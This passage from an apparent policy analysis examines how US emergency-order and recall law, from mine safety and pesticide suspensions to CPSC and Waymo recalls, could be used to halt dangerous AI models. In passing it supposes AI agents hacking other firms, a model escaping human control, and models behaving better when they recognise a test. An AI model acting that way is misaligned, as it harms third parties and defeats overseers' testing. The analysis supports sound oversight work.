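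*Meghrig* sounds stricter than the pesticide case, but it concerned a danger that had ended, so the justices did not have to decide how soon a future harm must arrive. Someone contesting an AI order would quote the word "immediately", and the government would quote the clause about later impact. The outcome would probably depend on the exact wording of the statute.

### Coal dust without a spark

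Mine inspectors decide underground, within hours, whether a danger is imminent, and companies have challenged their decisions for decades. On three occasions in the autumn of 1972, inspectors closed parts of the Old Ben Coal Corporation's mines after finding loose coal and dust, in places two feet deep. In one case, a damaged cable and a missing bolt on a vehicle's control panel could have produced a spark. The company argued that no explosion was about to happen because there was no measurable methane and no actual source of ignition.

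In *Old Ben Coal Corporation v. Interior Board of Mine Operations Appeals* (1975), the Seventh Circuit upheld all three orders. In the court's view, an inspector need not wait for a conveyor's rollers to rub against the coal and throw a spark. Under the test it applied from an earlier case, *Freeman*, a reasonable inspector must estimate that, if normal mining continued, the accident would be "at least just as probable as not" before anyone removed the danger. The *Freeman* court had also explained why "imminent" cannot mean "immediate". If it did, the accident would probably happen during the evacuation, and nobody would stay behind to make repairs, though the law allows this.

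Taken literally, the test requires even odds. But Old Ben fixed each problem by the following day, and it is hard to believe that an explosion was as likely as not in that time. The court probably applied the test more loosely than its wording suggests.

The Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission (FMSHRC), which hears challenges to inspectors' orders, later took a stricter line. FMSHRC's *Utah Power & Light Company* (1991) concerned two 20-ton vehicles called scoops, whose drivers could not see people on the far side. The scoops had run almost continuously for five years and been in about 15 accidents, none of which caused a miner to miss a day's work. One inspector looked at them in May 1990 and issued no order. In July a second inspector ran visibility tests and ordered both scoops out of the mine.

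The commission cancelled the order. It held that an inspector must find a reasonable potential for death or serious injury "within a short period of time". If any hazard that might someday cause a serious accident were enough, the emergency power would replace the ordinary one, under which an inspector cites a serious violation and the company corrects it. The commission also faulted the tests. In one, the scoop was parked with its blind spot towards a side passage, but in normal work it would have completed the turn and the driver would have seen the passage.

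In *Old Ben*, it would have taken only a common accident to cause an explosion. In *Utah Power*, the company had five years of use as evidence of how often the hazard led to serious injury. An AI developer whose model has been in public use for months could offer similar evidence against a claim that the model often causes harm, but a few months without incident are weak evidence about the risk of a rare catastrophe.

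The Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission (FMSHRC) can uphold an order even if the danger later proves smaller than the inspector thought. It considers whether the inspector's conclusion was objectively reasonable, given what the inspector knew or could reasonably have found out when issuing the order.

### The 2016 drug definition

DEA registers everyone who handles controlled drugs, from manufacturers to family doctors, and can suspend a registration immediately if it finds an imminent danger to public health or safety. Congress defined that danger in April 2016 in the Ensuring Patient Access and Effective Drug Enforcement Act. DEA must meet a strict test of timing and probability by showing that a threat is both immediate and substantially likely. The threatened harm need not be severe, because drug abuse counts even if nobody is physically hurt.

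DEA's immediate suspension orders fell sharply during the opioid epidemic, and critics blamed the law, but nearly all of the fall came before it passed. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Drug Enforcement Administration's Regulatory and Enforcement Efforts to Control* (2019) reports 59 orders in fiscal year 2011, 45 in 2012, 14 in 2013, 8 in 2014, 5 in 2015, 10 in 2016 and 6 in 2017. Members at a U.S. House of Representatives (2018) hearing used a higher count for 2011, 65, but the pattern is the same.

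DEA officials gave the Inspector General several other explanations. Two operations against Florida "pill mills", clinics that sold opioid prescriptions, had led to suspensions of 63 registrations and inflated the early figures. That is only part of the answer, because DEA issued just one order in Florida over the next five years. Officials also cited a court setback in February 2012, when a judge temporarily blocked the suspension of Cardinal Health, a large distributor, because he could not tell from the government's evidence how the company posed an imminent threat. He ruled for DEA later that month after seeing more evidence, but a DEA manager said suspensions began to slow after the case. The agency's lawyers and investigators also got on so badly that investigators became reluctant to propose suspensions.

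The law's later effect is harder to judge. Ashley testified that DEA had issued nine orders under the new definition by December 2017, but that the agency still wanted Congress to change it. Robert Patterson, a former acting head of DEA, told the Inspector General that if the harm had occurred a year before the investigator brought the case, the agency could not meet the standard and would have to use a slower procedure. The Washington Times (2017) reported that Senator Orrin Hatch, who had sponsored the law, defended it by saying that DEA had used the power little against distributors and manufacturers even before the law. The newspaper added that DEA had suspended none since 2012.

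Hatch was right about the timing, but the figures do not prove that the law did no harm. DEA issued 104 orders in fiscal years 2011 and 2012, and all but four were against pharmacies, doctors and other practitioners. Orders against large companies were so rare that the totals would not reveal whether lawyers had declined to bring one or two cases because of the new wording.

### An inequality for the decision

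All six definitions require some estimate of how likely the harm is, how bad it would be and how soon it would come. In an earlier pesticide case, over DDT, the D.C. Circuit (1971) told officials to consider both the magnitude and the likelihood of the harm during the proceedings. A simple inequality adds the cost of acting:

p × L > C

Here p is how much a shutdown would reduce the chance of the harm before ordinary procedure ends, L is the loss if the harm occurs, and C is the loss from keeping the system off for that time, including losses to users and any damage done by whatever they use instead. When the EPA refused to suspend DDT, it reasoned that farmers would turn to highly toxic alternatives and poisonings would follow. Users of a suspended AI model might similarly move to one with weaker safeguards.

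The following example uses invented numbers. Testers discover that a model can help criminals attack payment networks. The criminals would need four months to prepare. After that, there would be a 1% chance each month of an attack causing $10 billion in losses. A shutdown would remove that risk and cost $40 million a month.

| Invented example | 3-month procedure | 12-month procedure |
|---|---|---|
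| Months of risk before the procedure ends | 0 | 8 |
| Chance of the attack | 0 | About 8% |
| Expected harm (p × L) | $0 | $800 million |
| Cost of stopping now (C) | $120 million | $480 million |
| Does the inequality favour stopping now? | No | Yes |

Officials can hold a full hearing under the short procedure and still stop the model before the danger begins. Under the long procedure, an immediate shutdown prevents more harm than it costs, but it would be better to start the hearing now and shut the model down at the end of the fourth month. That would prevent the same harm for $320 million, but it works only if officials trust the estimate that criminals need four months.

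The length of the procedure affects whether stopping is worthwhile here because the danger starts late. If the 1% monthly risk began on the first day, the expected harm would be $100 million a month against a cost of $40 million, and stopping would be worthwhile under either timetable. A longer procedure would increase the expected harm and the cost of stopping in roughly the same proportion.

An order can satisfy the inequality and still be unlawful. An 8% chance is far below the even odds in *Freeman*, and a judge might not call it a "substantial likelihood" either. FIFRA's test comes closest to the inequality. The Justice Department says it lets the EPA suspend a pesticide if the risks of continued use during cancellation proceedings would outweigh the benefits. The inequality also leaves out what officials could learn from a hearing, which might reveal that the true monthly risk was 0.1%.

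### Harm under way and dangers found in testing

Suppose a company's AI agents are breaking into other firms' computers and stealing data. This would easily meet the timing requirement in every definition, but the harm requirement is harder to meet. The mining, workplace and product definitions require death or physical injury, and RCRA requires a danger to health or the environment, so even a large data theft would not qualify under them. If Congress wanted emergency orders to cover economic damage and attacks on infrastructure, it would have to name them in a definition written for AI.

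*Meghrig* would make an emergency order harder for the government to justify if the company has already switched the agents off. A past intrusion is evidence of danger, but officials would still have to show that another is likely. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act avoids this difficulty because its trigger is an incident that "has occurred", so officials could issue an order even after the company had fixed the cause.

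When testing shows that a model can do something harmful, someone still has to ask it to, get past the safeguards and use the result before harm occurs. Mine safety commissioners have split over whether a comparable hazard, methane, is an imminent danger. As the National Law Review's *Imminent danger rulings reveal divergent opinions among mine safety commissioners* reports, Commissioners Jordan and Cohen concluded that methane at an explosive concentration in an active work area is an imminent danger whether or not there is a ready source of ignition. Commissioners Althen and Young dissented, citing conditions in the mine that made an explosion less likely.

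If a chatbot has hundreds of millions of users, it is reasonable to assume that someone will try any misuse that needs little skill. The dust argument is strong in such cases, and officials should not have to identify the culprit in advance. The argument is weaker for misuse involving a pathogen, because the user also needs a laboratory, materials and training. Officials would then need evidence that people with those means exist and are likely to use the model.

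Officials would also need to test the model as the public uses it. A test run with the safeguards switched off has the same weakness as the parked scoop in Utah, because it shows what could happen under conditions that normal operation may never produce. Such a test can still be useful evidence if officials also show how easily users get around the safeguards.

Anthropic responded to the June 2026 order by saying that other public models could find the same software flaws. If so, a criminal who lost access to Fable could use another model, and the shutdown would have reduced the risk very little. The relevant measure is how much danger the order removes, which can be close to zero even when the model itself is dangerous.

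### Stolen or published weights

When a developer is about to publish a dangerous model's weights, officials may have only hours to prevent harm that may be a year away. If "imminent" referred only to the time until somebody is hurt, officials would have to wait until an order was useless. The food and drug regulation *Imminent hazard to the public health*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, avoids this by allowing officials to declare an imminent hazard "at any point in the chain of events" that may ultimately lead to harm. Publication is such a point, and so is a thief's attempt to copy the weights.

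An AI statute should say this explicitly, because the six definitions in the table do not. Officials would still have to show that publication was likely to lead to harm. Publication cannot be undone, which makes delay riskier, but that does not make the model dangerous.

After publication, an order against the developer would do little, but orders to the websites that host copies could slow the spread. The inequality should count only the harm that this delay would prevent. Under the mining definition, if nobody can ever remove the danger, any future harm will come "before" its removal, so the time limit disappears. The *Utah Power* requirement of harm within a short period would restore the limit.

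### A small chance of catastrophe at an unknown date

Now suppose, again with invented numbers, that experts estimate a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that a model will escape human control and kill a million people, but have no idea when it would happen. The expected loss is 1,000 lives a year. But the chance of disaster during a nine-month procedure is less than 1 in 1,000, which is not "likely" under any ordinary reading. Only RCRA's "may present" standard comes close to covering this risk.

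Imminence may be the wrong trigger for emergency orders against catastrophic risks. It works well for hazards that build up visibly, such as dust on a mine floor, because an inspector can act when the pile gets too high. A catastrophe at an unknown date may give no warning. The chance of it in any particular month could stay tiny until the month it happens, so an official who had to wait for imminence would never act in time. On this view, the size and irreversibility of the harm should be enough to justify an order. The proposed FRONTIER Act comes close to this approach because it relies mainly on a high threshold of harm.

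The reply is that dropping the imminence requirement removes the limit on the power. An official can multiply a tiny probability by an enormous loss and get a figure larger than any cost of the order. Judges have no good way to tell a risk of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 100,000, though that difference could decide the case. The same finding would support an order against every leading developer, on any day and for as long as the risk lasted. The mine commission raised the same objection about the scoops, where far less was at stake.

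The pesticide clock is also hard to apply to AI in the United States. It depends on an ordinary procedure whose length officials can estimate, and no federal agency has a general procedure for withdrawing an AI model after a hearing. If ordinary relief will never come, every future harm counts as arriving before it, and the clock sets no limit. A court would probably refuse to read a statute that way, but it would then have to invent another timetable.

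Mining law lets regulators act before a danger is imminent. The U.S. Code's *Procedures to counteract dangerous conditions* has a separate process for conditions that "have not yet resulted in an imminent danger", if existing technology cannot fix them and nobody can give reasonable assurance that continued mining will not lead to an imminent danger. The inspector issues a notice instead of clearing the mine, and the Secretary of Labor investigates further before deciding what to do.

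A similar route for AI would let the government restrict a model because of a small chance of catastrophe, but only after the developer had seen the estimate and had a chance to challenge it. The government would still have to show imminence to act before the hearing. The public would bear the risk during the hearing, which in the invented example is an expected loss of 750 lives over nine months. That risk is a strong reason to keep the hearing short, but a much weaker reason to abolish it.

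## Gathering enough evidence: drugs, pesticides and workplaces

American courts have upheld an emergency order even though the judge openly distrusted the evidence, and have rejected others when nobody doubted that the product was dangerous. Officials building a case against an AI system therefore need to know which gaps in the evidence courts will accept.

### Phenformin: between 10 and 700 deaths

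Phenformin controlled blood sugar in adults whose diabetes did not yet require insulin, but it could cause lactic acidosis, a build-up of acid in the blood that killed about half the people who developed it. In October 1976 an FDA advisory committee unanimously recommended taking the drug off the market. In April 1977 the Health Research Group, a consumer organisation, petitioned the Secretary of Health, Education and Welfare to suspend it as an imminent hazard. The FDA held a public hearing in May. The Secretary signed the order on July 25, 94 days after the petition, using the power for the first time.

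The FDA's drug bureau had to estimate how many people would die if the government followed its ordinary procedure instead. From manufacturers' data, foreign research and hospital reports, it estimated 0.25 to 4 cases of lactic acidosis a year per 1,000 users, of which 0.125 to 2 would be fatal. That death rate was 5 to 80 times the rate for other widely used drugs known to kill some patients even when doctors prescribed them properly, and it amounted to 4 to 60 deaths a month. Ordinary withdrawal would take six to twelve months, during which 10 to 700 people could die. This range was rough, because its high end was 70 times its low end, and the low end didn't match the monthly estimate, since four deaths a month for six months is 24.

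The Secretary weighed the severity and likelihood of the harm against the risk to patients of stopping the drug suddenly. He also considered whether ordinary proceedings would probably end in withdrawal, and whether anything short of suspension would protect the public.

Seven doctors and six patients sued to block the order, but Judge Corcoran (1977) refused in *Forsham v. Califano*. The challengers pointed out that much of the data was old, but he accepted the FDA's answer that it had worked out the size of the risk only after re-examining the data that summer. They also argued that new warning labels might be enough. Corcoran found it reasonable to conclude that labels would not reduce use fast enough "with so many lives at stake". At that early stage of the case, he assumed the FDA's projection was valid, so the ruling doesn't show that the projection would have held up at trial.

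The order also gave patients 90 days to switch to other treatments. By the government's monthly figures, 12 to 180 people might have died in that time if patients had kept using the drug at the same rate. Corcoran still thought an orderly withdrawal was sensible. His view suggests that an emergency order can include a wind-down period if officials explain who needs it.

### 2,4,5-T: a doubtful study before the spraying season

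Pesticide law gives the EPA two ways to suspend a product while the agency decides whether to cancel it. If the manufacturer asks for an expedited hearing, an ordinary suspension can't take effect until after the hearing, but an emergency suspension can. The EPA first used the emergency power on February 28, 1979, against most uses of two weedkillers, 2,4,5-T and Silvex.

The previous summer, nine women around Alsea, Oregon, had blamed forest spraying for their miscarriages. Reviewers, mostly obstetricians and gynaecologists, examined the cases and concluded that the data did not demonstrate a link. The EPA then turned to researchers at Colorado State University, who collected six years of hospital records and compared the ratio of hospitalised miscarriages to live births in the sprayed region and in an area of eastern Oregon. The ratio was higher in the sprayed region, and it rose and fell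 with the amount of spraying two or three months earlier. The researchers warned that this correlation did not necessarily mean the spraying had caused the miscarriages.

The EPA also had animal studies of TCDD, a contaminant in both products. In a study by Dow, the main manufacturer, more rat pups died in some generations at the lowest dose tested, 0.001 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per day.

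In *Dow Chemical Co. v. Blum* (1979), Judge Harvey had to decide what "emergency" meant, since the statute didn't define it. He asked whether serious harm was substantially likely during the three or four months that a suspension hearing would take. He listed five factors: how serious, how immediate and how probable the harm was, what the public would lose without the product, and what information the agency had when it acted.

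Dow argued that women in the sprayed region might have been more likely to go to hospital. It pointed out that the researchers had left out Idaho hospitals that treated women from the comparison area, and said that a single unusual month, June 1976, might explain the result. Harvey agreed that several of these objections cast serious doubt on the study, but Dow had no hard data to support them. A more thorough study would not have been ready in time for the spraying season that began in March. Harvey left the orders in force "with great reluctance", adding that he would not have issued them himself on that evidence.

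The EPA had even less evidence against Silvex. Nobody had studied its effect on human pregnancies. The EPA relied on the animal studies, Silvex's chemical similarity to 2,4,5-T, and the likelihood that users would switch from 2,4,5-T to Silvex. *Dow* offers some support for letting a regulator suspend two AI models built on the same base after testing only one, although the shared contaminant gave the EPA a specific reason to expect the same harm from both products.

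### Dinoseb: the crops nobody studied

The EPA suspended dinoseb on October 7, 1986, after preliminary studies linked it to birth defects and male sterility. Farmers had used it for nearly forty years, mainly to kill weeds. The courts accepted the health evidence but ruled against the EPA because of how it had handled the costs.

The EPA gave its economists about two weeks to assess nearly 100 crops. They started with the largest crops and, as one of them later testified, "flat ran out of resources" at green peas and snap beans, the sixth and seventh on the list. They never assessed raspberries. The Pacific Northwest grew 95% of the nation's commercial raspberries, and its growers had no good substitute for dinoseb. In the region's pea fields, only dinoseb controlled black nightshade, a weed with toxic berries about the size of a pea. Growers in the region stood to lose $39.2 million in a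 year. The EPA's summary listed the weedkiller paraquat as an alternative for the berry crops, but paraquat was not registered for use on them.

In *Love v. Thomas* (1988), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that the order was arbitrary. Judge Kozinski, writing for the court, faulted the EPA's timing as well as its economics. The EPA had hurried mainly because potatoes are sprayed in early autumn, but farmers had already treated the crop by the time it published the order on October 14. Northwestern growers would not spray until March or April. A suspension hearing would have taken about four months, so the EPA could have held one over the winter.

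Kozinski limited the ruling to these facts. The EPA may still act before it has studied every region if human health is imminently threatened. The court also allowed EPA officials to testify about what they had considered, because an order issued without a hearing leaves little record to review. Officials who sign an emergency order should therefore expect to answer questions about how they prepared it.

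### DCPA: eleven years from request to suspension

The EPA did not issue another emergency suspension for almost 40 years. Its next one, *Pesticides; Emergency Order Suspending the Registrations of All Pesticide Products* (2024), concerned DCPA, a weedkiller used on crops such as broccoli and onions. In 2013 the agency had told DCPA's only manufacturer, AMVAC, to test whether the chemical affected the thyroid in developing animals and to submit the data by January 2016 (EPA, 2024). In April 2022 the EPA moved to suspend part of AMVAC's registration over the missing data, and AMVAC delivered the study four months later.

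The study showed that the pesticide DCPA altered thyroid hormones in rat fetuses at a dose of 1 milligram per kilogram of body weight a day, while their mothers showed no thyroid harm at 10 milligrams per kilogram. The EPA estimated that some workers received up to 2.42 milligrams per kilogram a day. A pregnant worker could therefore feel well while the exposure harmed her child's brain. Doctors would be unlikely to trace the child's problems to the pesticide years later, so there was little point in waiting for identified victims.

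This time the EPA studied the costs crop by crop, citing *Love v. Thomas*. It estimated that growers of bok choy, collards and kale could lose up to 20% of gross revenue. Most broccoli and cabbage growers who sowed directly in the field would pay about $40 more an acre if they could hire people to weed by hand, and could lose over $700 an acre if they could not.

AMVAC had already voluntarily stopped selling the product in April 2024. The EPA answered that it could not enforce the promise, that AMVAC could resume sales at any time, and that growers still had stock. An AI developer that paused a model without a binding commitment would face the same objections, though the one about remaining stock would apply only if customers held copies of the model.

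AMVAC agreed to cancel its products less than two weeks after the suspension, so no court ruled on the evidence. The company could have argued that the EPA issued the order two years after receiving the study, longer than the 18 months the agency assumed a full cancellation hearing would take.

### Asbestos: eighty lives, or forty

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) can issue an emergency temporary standard if workers face a "grave danger" and the standard is "necessary" to protect them. Such a standard is a rule, not an order, but as with emergency orders, the agency acts first and hears objections afterwards. Courts demand more evidence for these standards than for a pesticide suspension.

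In November 1983 OSHA cut the permitted level of asbestos in workplace air from 2 fibres per cubic centimetre to 0.5. It drew on eleven studies of about 53,000 workers and estimated that six months at the lower level would eventually save at least 80 lives. Judge Jolly (1984), writing for the Fifth Circuit appeals court in *Asbestos Information Association/North America v. Occupational Safety and Health Administration*, accepted that 80 deaths would be a grave danger. He also rejected the industry's argument that an agency cannot declare an emergency without new information, because that rule would prevent an agency that had failed to act on a danger from ever correcting its mistake.

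But OSHA's own data did not support the figure. OSHA attributed 57 of the 80 lives to drywall construction, although about three-quarters of the workers there were already breathing air with only 0.2 fibres per cubic centimetre. Correcting for this cut the total to about 40. OSHA had also applied risks measured over long periods to a six-month period, one-ninetieth of a 45-year working life, which magnified every uncertainty in the estimate.

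Jolly also objected that most employers would have complied by giving workers respirators, which existing rules already required in heavy dust. That objection would have defeated the standard even if the estimate of 80 lives saved was right. OSHA's lawyer said the agency believed it could not enforce that requirement for construction and demolition workers without first measuring the air. The judges replied that fear of losing an enforcement case hardly justified using emergency powers. OSHA had also at first given the court only the seven expert reviews it relied on, and the judges had to ask for the unfavourable ones.

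### The vaccine-or-test rule: strong numbers, wrong power

On November 5, 2021, OSHA required employers with at least 100 workers to ensure that their staff were either vaccinated against COVID-19 or tested weekly and masked. OSHA (2021) defended the rule as its expert judgment of what was needed to reduce transmission at work. It estimated that the rule would save more than 6,500 lives in six months, about 80 times the asbestos figure.

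The Fifth Circuit's *BST Holdings, LLC v. Occupational Safety and Health Administration* (2021) kept in place a stay that the court had granted the day after the rule came out. The judges objected that the rule treated a security guard alone on a night shift like a meatpacker in a crowded plant, yet left out companies with fewer than 100 workers. After challengers filed in all twelve regional appeals courts, a judicial panel sent the cases to the Sixth Circuit, which lifted the stay on December 17, according to the *Plaintiffs' Notice of Supplemental Authority* (2021) in another vaccine case.

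The Supreme Court suspended the rule again on January 13, 2022, by six votes to three, in *National Federation of Independent Business v. OSHA*. The majority held that OSHA could regulate only dangers of work, and that in most jobs COVID-19 was a danger of everyday life. They did not dispute that the virus was dangerous, and they said OSHA could target jobs with a special risk, such as research on the virus.

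Officials therefore have to prove the kind of danger their statute covers. Commerce's June 2026 letter to Anthropic was open to challenge on the same point.

### What the surviving orders had in common

| Measure | Time from key evidence to action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Phenformin | 9 months after the committee's recommendation | Court refused to block it |
| 2,4,5-T | About a month after the final report | Court refused to suspend it |
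| Dinoseb | Over 3 months after two manufacturers' studies | Court found it arbitrary |
| DCPA | 2 years after the rat study | Manufacturer cancelled the product |
| Asbestos | About 4 months after the risk assessment | Court struck it down |
| Vaccine-or-test rule | About 20 months after the pandemic began | Supreme Court suspended it |

In the two cases where the agency's action survived, the agency could say what would happen during the months a hearing would take, and why milder steps or existing products made immediate action reasonable. The EPA could not explain the hurry over dinoseb in the Northwest, and OSHA could not explain why its existing asbestos rules were inadequate. Neither speed nor the quality of the science explains the results. The fastest order survived even though it rested on the most disputed study, while the asbestos standard failed with a record that filled nine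 large boxes.

These cases are few, and both successful defences came from single trial judges ruling on requests for interim relief. OSHA also had to meet a stricter standard of review. Still, officials who already have respectable evidence of danger would probably gain more by spending a day on costs, alternatives and timing than by testing the danger again.

### Using AI logs, tests and company reports

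Incident logs are the closest AI equivalent of the phenformin data, because officials can turn them into a rate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that logs show 2 to 10 break-ins into other companies' computers for every million tasks that an AI agent performs. If customers run 5 million tasks a month, officials should expect 10 to 50 break-ins a month, or 90 to 450 during a nine-month procedure. If half of those tasks already run with a fix that blocks the behaviour, officials have to halve the estimate to avoid repeating OSHA's drywall mistake.

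Like the Alsea hospital records, logs include only what somebody noticed and wrote down. A developer that monitors its agents closely will record more incidents than a careless competitor whose agents behave just as badly. Officials comparing the two companies need to check how each detects incidents.

If testers run a model *n* times and see no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. A clean run of 1,000 tests is compatible with a failure rate of 0.3%, or 15,000 failures in 5 million tasks, so a developer cannot use it to rule out rare failures. Officials who have seen one successful jailbreak know that it is possible, but they also need to know how many attempts failed before they can judge how often it works or how much skill it takes.

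A company's own risk reports can be the best evidence against it. Manufacturers supplied important studies in all three pesticide cases. But the threat of a shutdown order can discourage testing, so officials also need the power to demand a particular test by a fixed date. There should probably be a penalty for missing that date, since in the DCPA case AMVAC delivered its study only after the EPA moved to suspend its registration.

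Test results can mislead if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, a problem that does not arise with laboratory rats. Suppose a model shows signs of recognising the test in 90% of runs and misbehaves in 1% of all runs. If it always behaves well when it shows those signs, all the misbehaviour occurs in the other 10% of runs, where the rate is 10%. The overall rate of 1% would then understate the danger tenfold.

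Tests can also overstate the risk, because a model may break rules in a scenario that it treats as fiction and follow them in real work. Officials should report results separately for runs with and without signs that the model recognised the test, while admitting that a model may recognise a test without showing it. Records from real use are better evidence where they exist. Where they don't, testers can replay real tasks with as few artificial details as possible. Harvey's ruling suggests that a court may accept several imperfect sources that support the same conclusion, but only if officials disclose the flaws.

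### What the file should contain

The asbestos record filled boxes and the Pentagon's memorandum supporting its exclusion of Anthropic ran to four pages, but length matters less than whether the file answers the objections a judge is likely to hear. For an order against an AI system, it should contain:

1. The original logs or transcripts, with the model version, settings, safeguards and date, and the name of whoever supplied them. A written note should record anything officials learned by word of mouth.
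2. A repeat of the key test by people independent of the original source, counting failures as well as successes.
3. The same test on other public models, to show how much danger the order would remove.
4. A range for the harm expected before a hearing could finish, with the arithmetic.
5. The main groups who rely on the system, what each could use instead, and which groups officials had no time to study.
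6. Any fix or voluntary pause the company has offered, and why it and the existing rules are not enough.
7. The event that makes waiting dangerous, with a check on the day of signing that it has not already happened.
8. The company's reply, if there was time to get one, and every expert review, including those that oppose the order.

Officials with only a few hours may have to leave the fifth item rough, and *Love v. Thomas* allows some leeway for that when lives are at risk. They should still record their reasons before they act, because a court judges an order on the reasons the agency gave at the time. OSHA had based its asbestos standard on saving 80 lives, so when the estimate fell to about 40, the judges declined to consider whether 40 would have been enough. An official who expects a system to cause 80 deaths, but would stop it to prevent 20, should write down that 20 would be enough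 before signing the order.

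## Choosing the measure: lessons from product recalls

Officials who have good evidence that an AI system is dangerous still have to decide how much of it to stop. They usually aim for the least restrictive measure that reduces the danger to an acceptable level. A stricter order harms people who were using the system safely and gives the company an easy argument in court. OSHA's asbestos standard failed in court partly because existing rules on respirators might have been enough.

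For a model that a company serves from its own computers, the main measures run roughly from mild to strict:

1. A public warning tells people about the danger and leaves the model running.
2. Throttling limits how fast or how much each customer can use the model.
3. Disabling one capability, such as browsing the web, leaves the rest available.
4. Suspending access cuts off some or all customers, while the developer's staff can still run the model to repair it.
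5. A full shutdown stops the model for everyone.

Disabling a capability that few customers use may be less disruptive than throttling everyone, so officials have to compare the measures case by case. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act mentions several measures but leaves the choice largely to the Secretary. Product regulators have made similar choices in recalls for decades. Under US law, a recall can mean a repair, a replacement or a refund, and often the product never goes back to the manufacturer.

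### Household products: a hearing, a lawsuit or a deal

The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) normally has to offer a company a trial-type hearing before it can force a recall. Section 15 of the Consumer Product Safety Act (*Substantial product hazards* in the U.S. Code) requires this before the CPSC orders the company to stop distributing a product, warn buyers, or repair, replace or refund it. In the meantime, the CPSC can ask a judge to halt distribution for up to 30 days at a time.

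This can take years. In July 2021 the commission authorised a complaint against Amazon, according to CPSC's *Amazon Ordered to Implement Notification and Refund Remedies*. The case covered more than 400,000 products, including faulty carbon monoxide detectors. The final order came in January 2025, and CPSC announced that a federal court upheld it on November 24, 2026. The case was slower than most because Amazon denied that it was legally the distributor of goods it handled for other sellers.

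If a product is "imminently hazardous", the commission can sue in federal court under section 12 of the Act, and the judge can grant whatever relief is necessary to protect the public, including a recall. Once the commission has filed the suit and notified the manufacturer, it can also order the company, without a hearing, to stop distribution and warn buyers. This is an emergency order in the strict sense, but the commission must rescind it if the judge finds that the product is not imminently hazardous.

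The commission has hardly ever used section 12. A 1987 suit over all-terrain vehicles ended in a settlement, CPSC's *Final Consent Decree* (1988). CPSC (2026) described a suit it filed on July 22, 2026 as the first use of the power in nearly four decades. That suit concerns Lakkzoom immersion heaters, which cost $20 to $40 and warm water in baths and pools. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Permanent Declaratory and Ancillary Relief* (2026) reports 235 fire-related incidents since December 2022 and at least 98,000 heaters sold. In tests out of water, flames escaped from the heaters about a minute after testers plugged them in. Similarly priced heaters with an automatic cut-off did not ignite.

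That comparison makes a recall easy to justify, because buyers can replace the heater at little cost. But the government did not sue until more than three and a half years after customers began reporting fires. Arnold & Porter's *A New Era in CPSC Enforcement* (2026) adds that it is unclear whether the two Chinese companies have any presence in the United States, so winning may have little practical effect.

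Since both compulsory routes are slow or cumbersome, the commission negotiates most recalls. A negotiated recall still has legal force, because federal law prohibits anyone from selling a product under a recall agreed with the commission. An AI developer's promise to withdraw a model has no such force today. Congress could change that, which would answer the objection the EPA raised when the maker of the weedkiller DCPA voluntarily stopped selling it.

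### Peloton: what a warning can do

In 2021 the commission asked the exercise company Peloton to recall its Tread+ treadmill, but Peloton refused. On Saturday, April 17 (Axios, *U.S. regulator warns against Peloton treadmill after child death*, 2021), the commission warned the public. It knew of 39 incidents, including the death of a child. It told households with small children or pets to stop using the treadmill, and said that anyone who had to keep using it should do so only in a locked room.

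CPSC normally has to give a company 15 days' notice before publishing information about its product. It can shorten that period if it finds that public health and safety require it, as it did here. Peloton could still respond publicly, because CPSC had to print a summary of its reply, which called the warning "inaccurate and misleading" and said the treadmill was safe if people followed the instructions.

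A Consumer Reports safety manager, quoted in American Spa's *CPSC Warns Consumers About Peloton Tread*, said the agency could do little at that point beyond alerting the public. Yet on May 5, 18 days after the warning, Peloton agreed to stop selling the machine and offer full refunds. CPSC's acting chairman credited "weeks of intense negotiation" for the agreement, and Peloton's chief executive apologised for the company's first response (CPSC, 2021). By then, reported incidents had passed 70, perhaps partly because the warning had prompted owners to come forward. CPSC's *Peloton Agrees to Pay $19 Million Civil Penalty* (2023) reports that the company settled charges that it had reported the hazard too late and had distributed recalled treadmills.

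The warning probably helped because Peloton had a brand to protect and wanted to keep selling to the same customers. The same tactic failed with the maker of Laboomkey immersion heaters. CPSC told owners to throw the heaters away and said they would get no remedy because the manufacturer refused to cooperate. A large AI developer is more like Peloton, while someone who publishes a model's weights anonymously has little to lose from bad publicity.

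Warnings can also be less effective for AI than for treadmills. A parent who reads about the Tread+ can keep a child away from it. But if a model helps criminals break into company networks, the danger falls on those companies rather than on the model's ordinary users, and a detailed warning shows other criminals what the model can do. Warnings work better when the users themselves are in danger, as when a chatbot gives wrong drug doses, or when the likely victims can protect themselves by updating their software.

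### Food and medical devices: stop first, retrieve later

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can order recalls without going to court, but the steps differ for food and devices. Under a 2011 law, it must normally give a food company the chance to recall voluntarily. If the company refuses, the FDA can order it to stop distribution at once, and must offer an informal hearing within two days. The FDA can order a recall only after offering that hearing. It first did so in 2018, against a company whose kratom, a plant product sold as a supplement, had tested positive for salmonella.

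The FDA can order a company to stop distributing a medical device without first inviting a voluntary recall. The order also requires the company to tell doctors and hospitals to stop using the device. After the company's hearing, the FDA can extend the order to a recall. But the statute forbids a recall from hospitals if removing the device would pose a greater health risk than leaving it there.

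Both procedures separate stopping new supply from dealing with products customers already have. An AI statute could do the same. On the first day, when officials know least, they could stop a company from signing up new customers or releasing more copies. They could then decide within days, after hearing from the company and its main customers, whether existing users must also stop using the system.

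### Waymo: recall by software update

A carmaker that discovers a safety defect must report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) and fix it for free. For Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, that usually means sending new software to cars it owns. In its filing on a June recall, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo said it has no owners or dealers to notify. A company that hosts an AI model is in much the same position because it controls every running copy.

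On November 19, 2026, Waymo filed two recalls that each appear to cover its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). One concerned cars that did not stay stopped for police hand signals at intersections. Waymo had finished updating the software on November 6, so it had completed this recall before filing it. The other concerned cars that entered closed freeway lanes. Waymo counted eight such incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9, with no collisions or injuries. Waymo was still working on a fix for this problem (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026).

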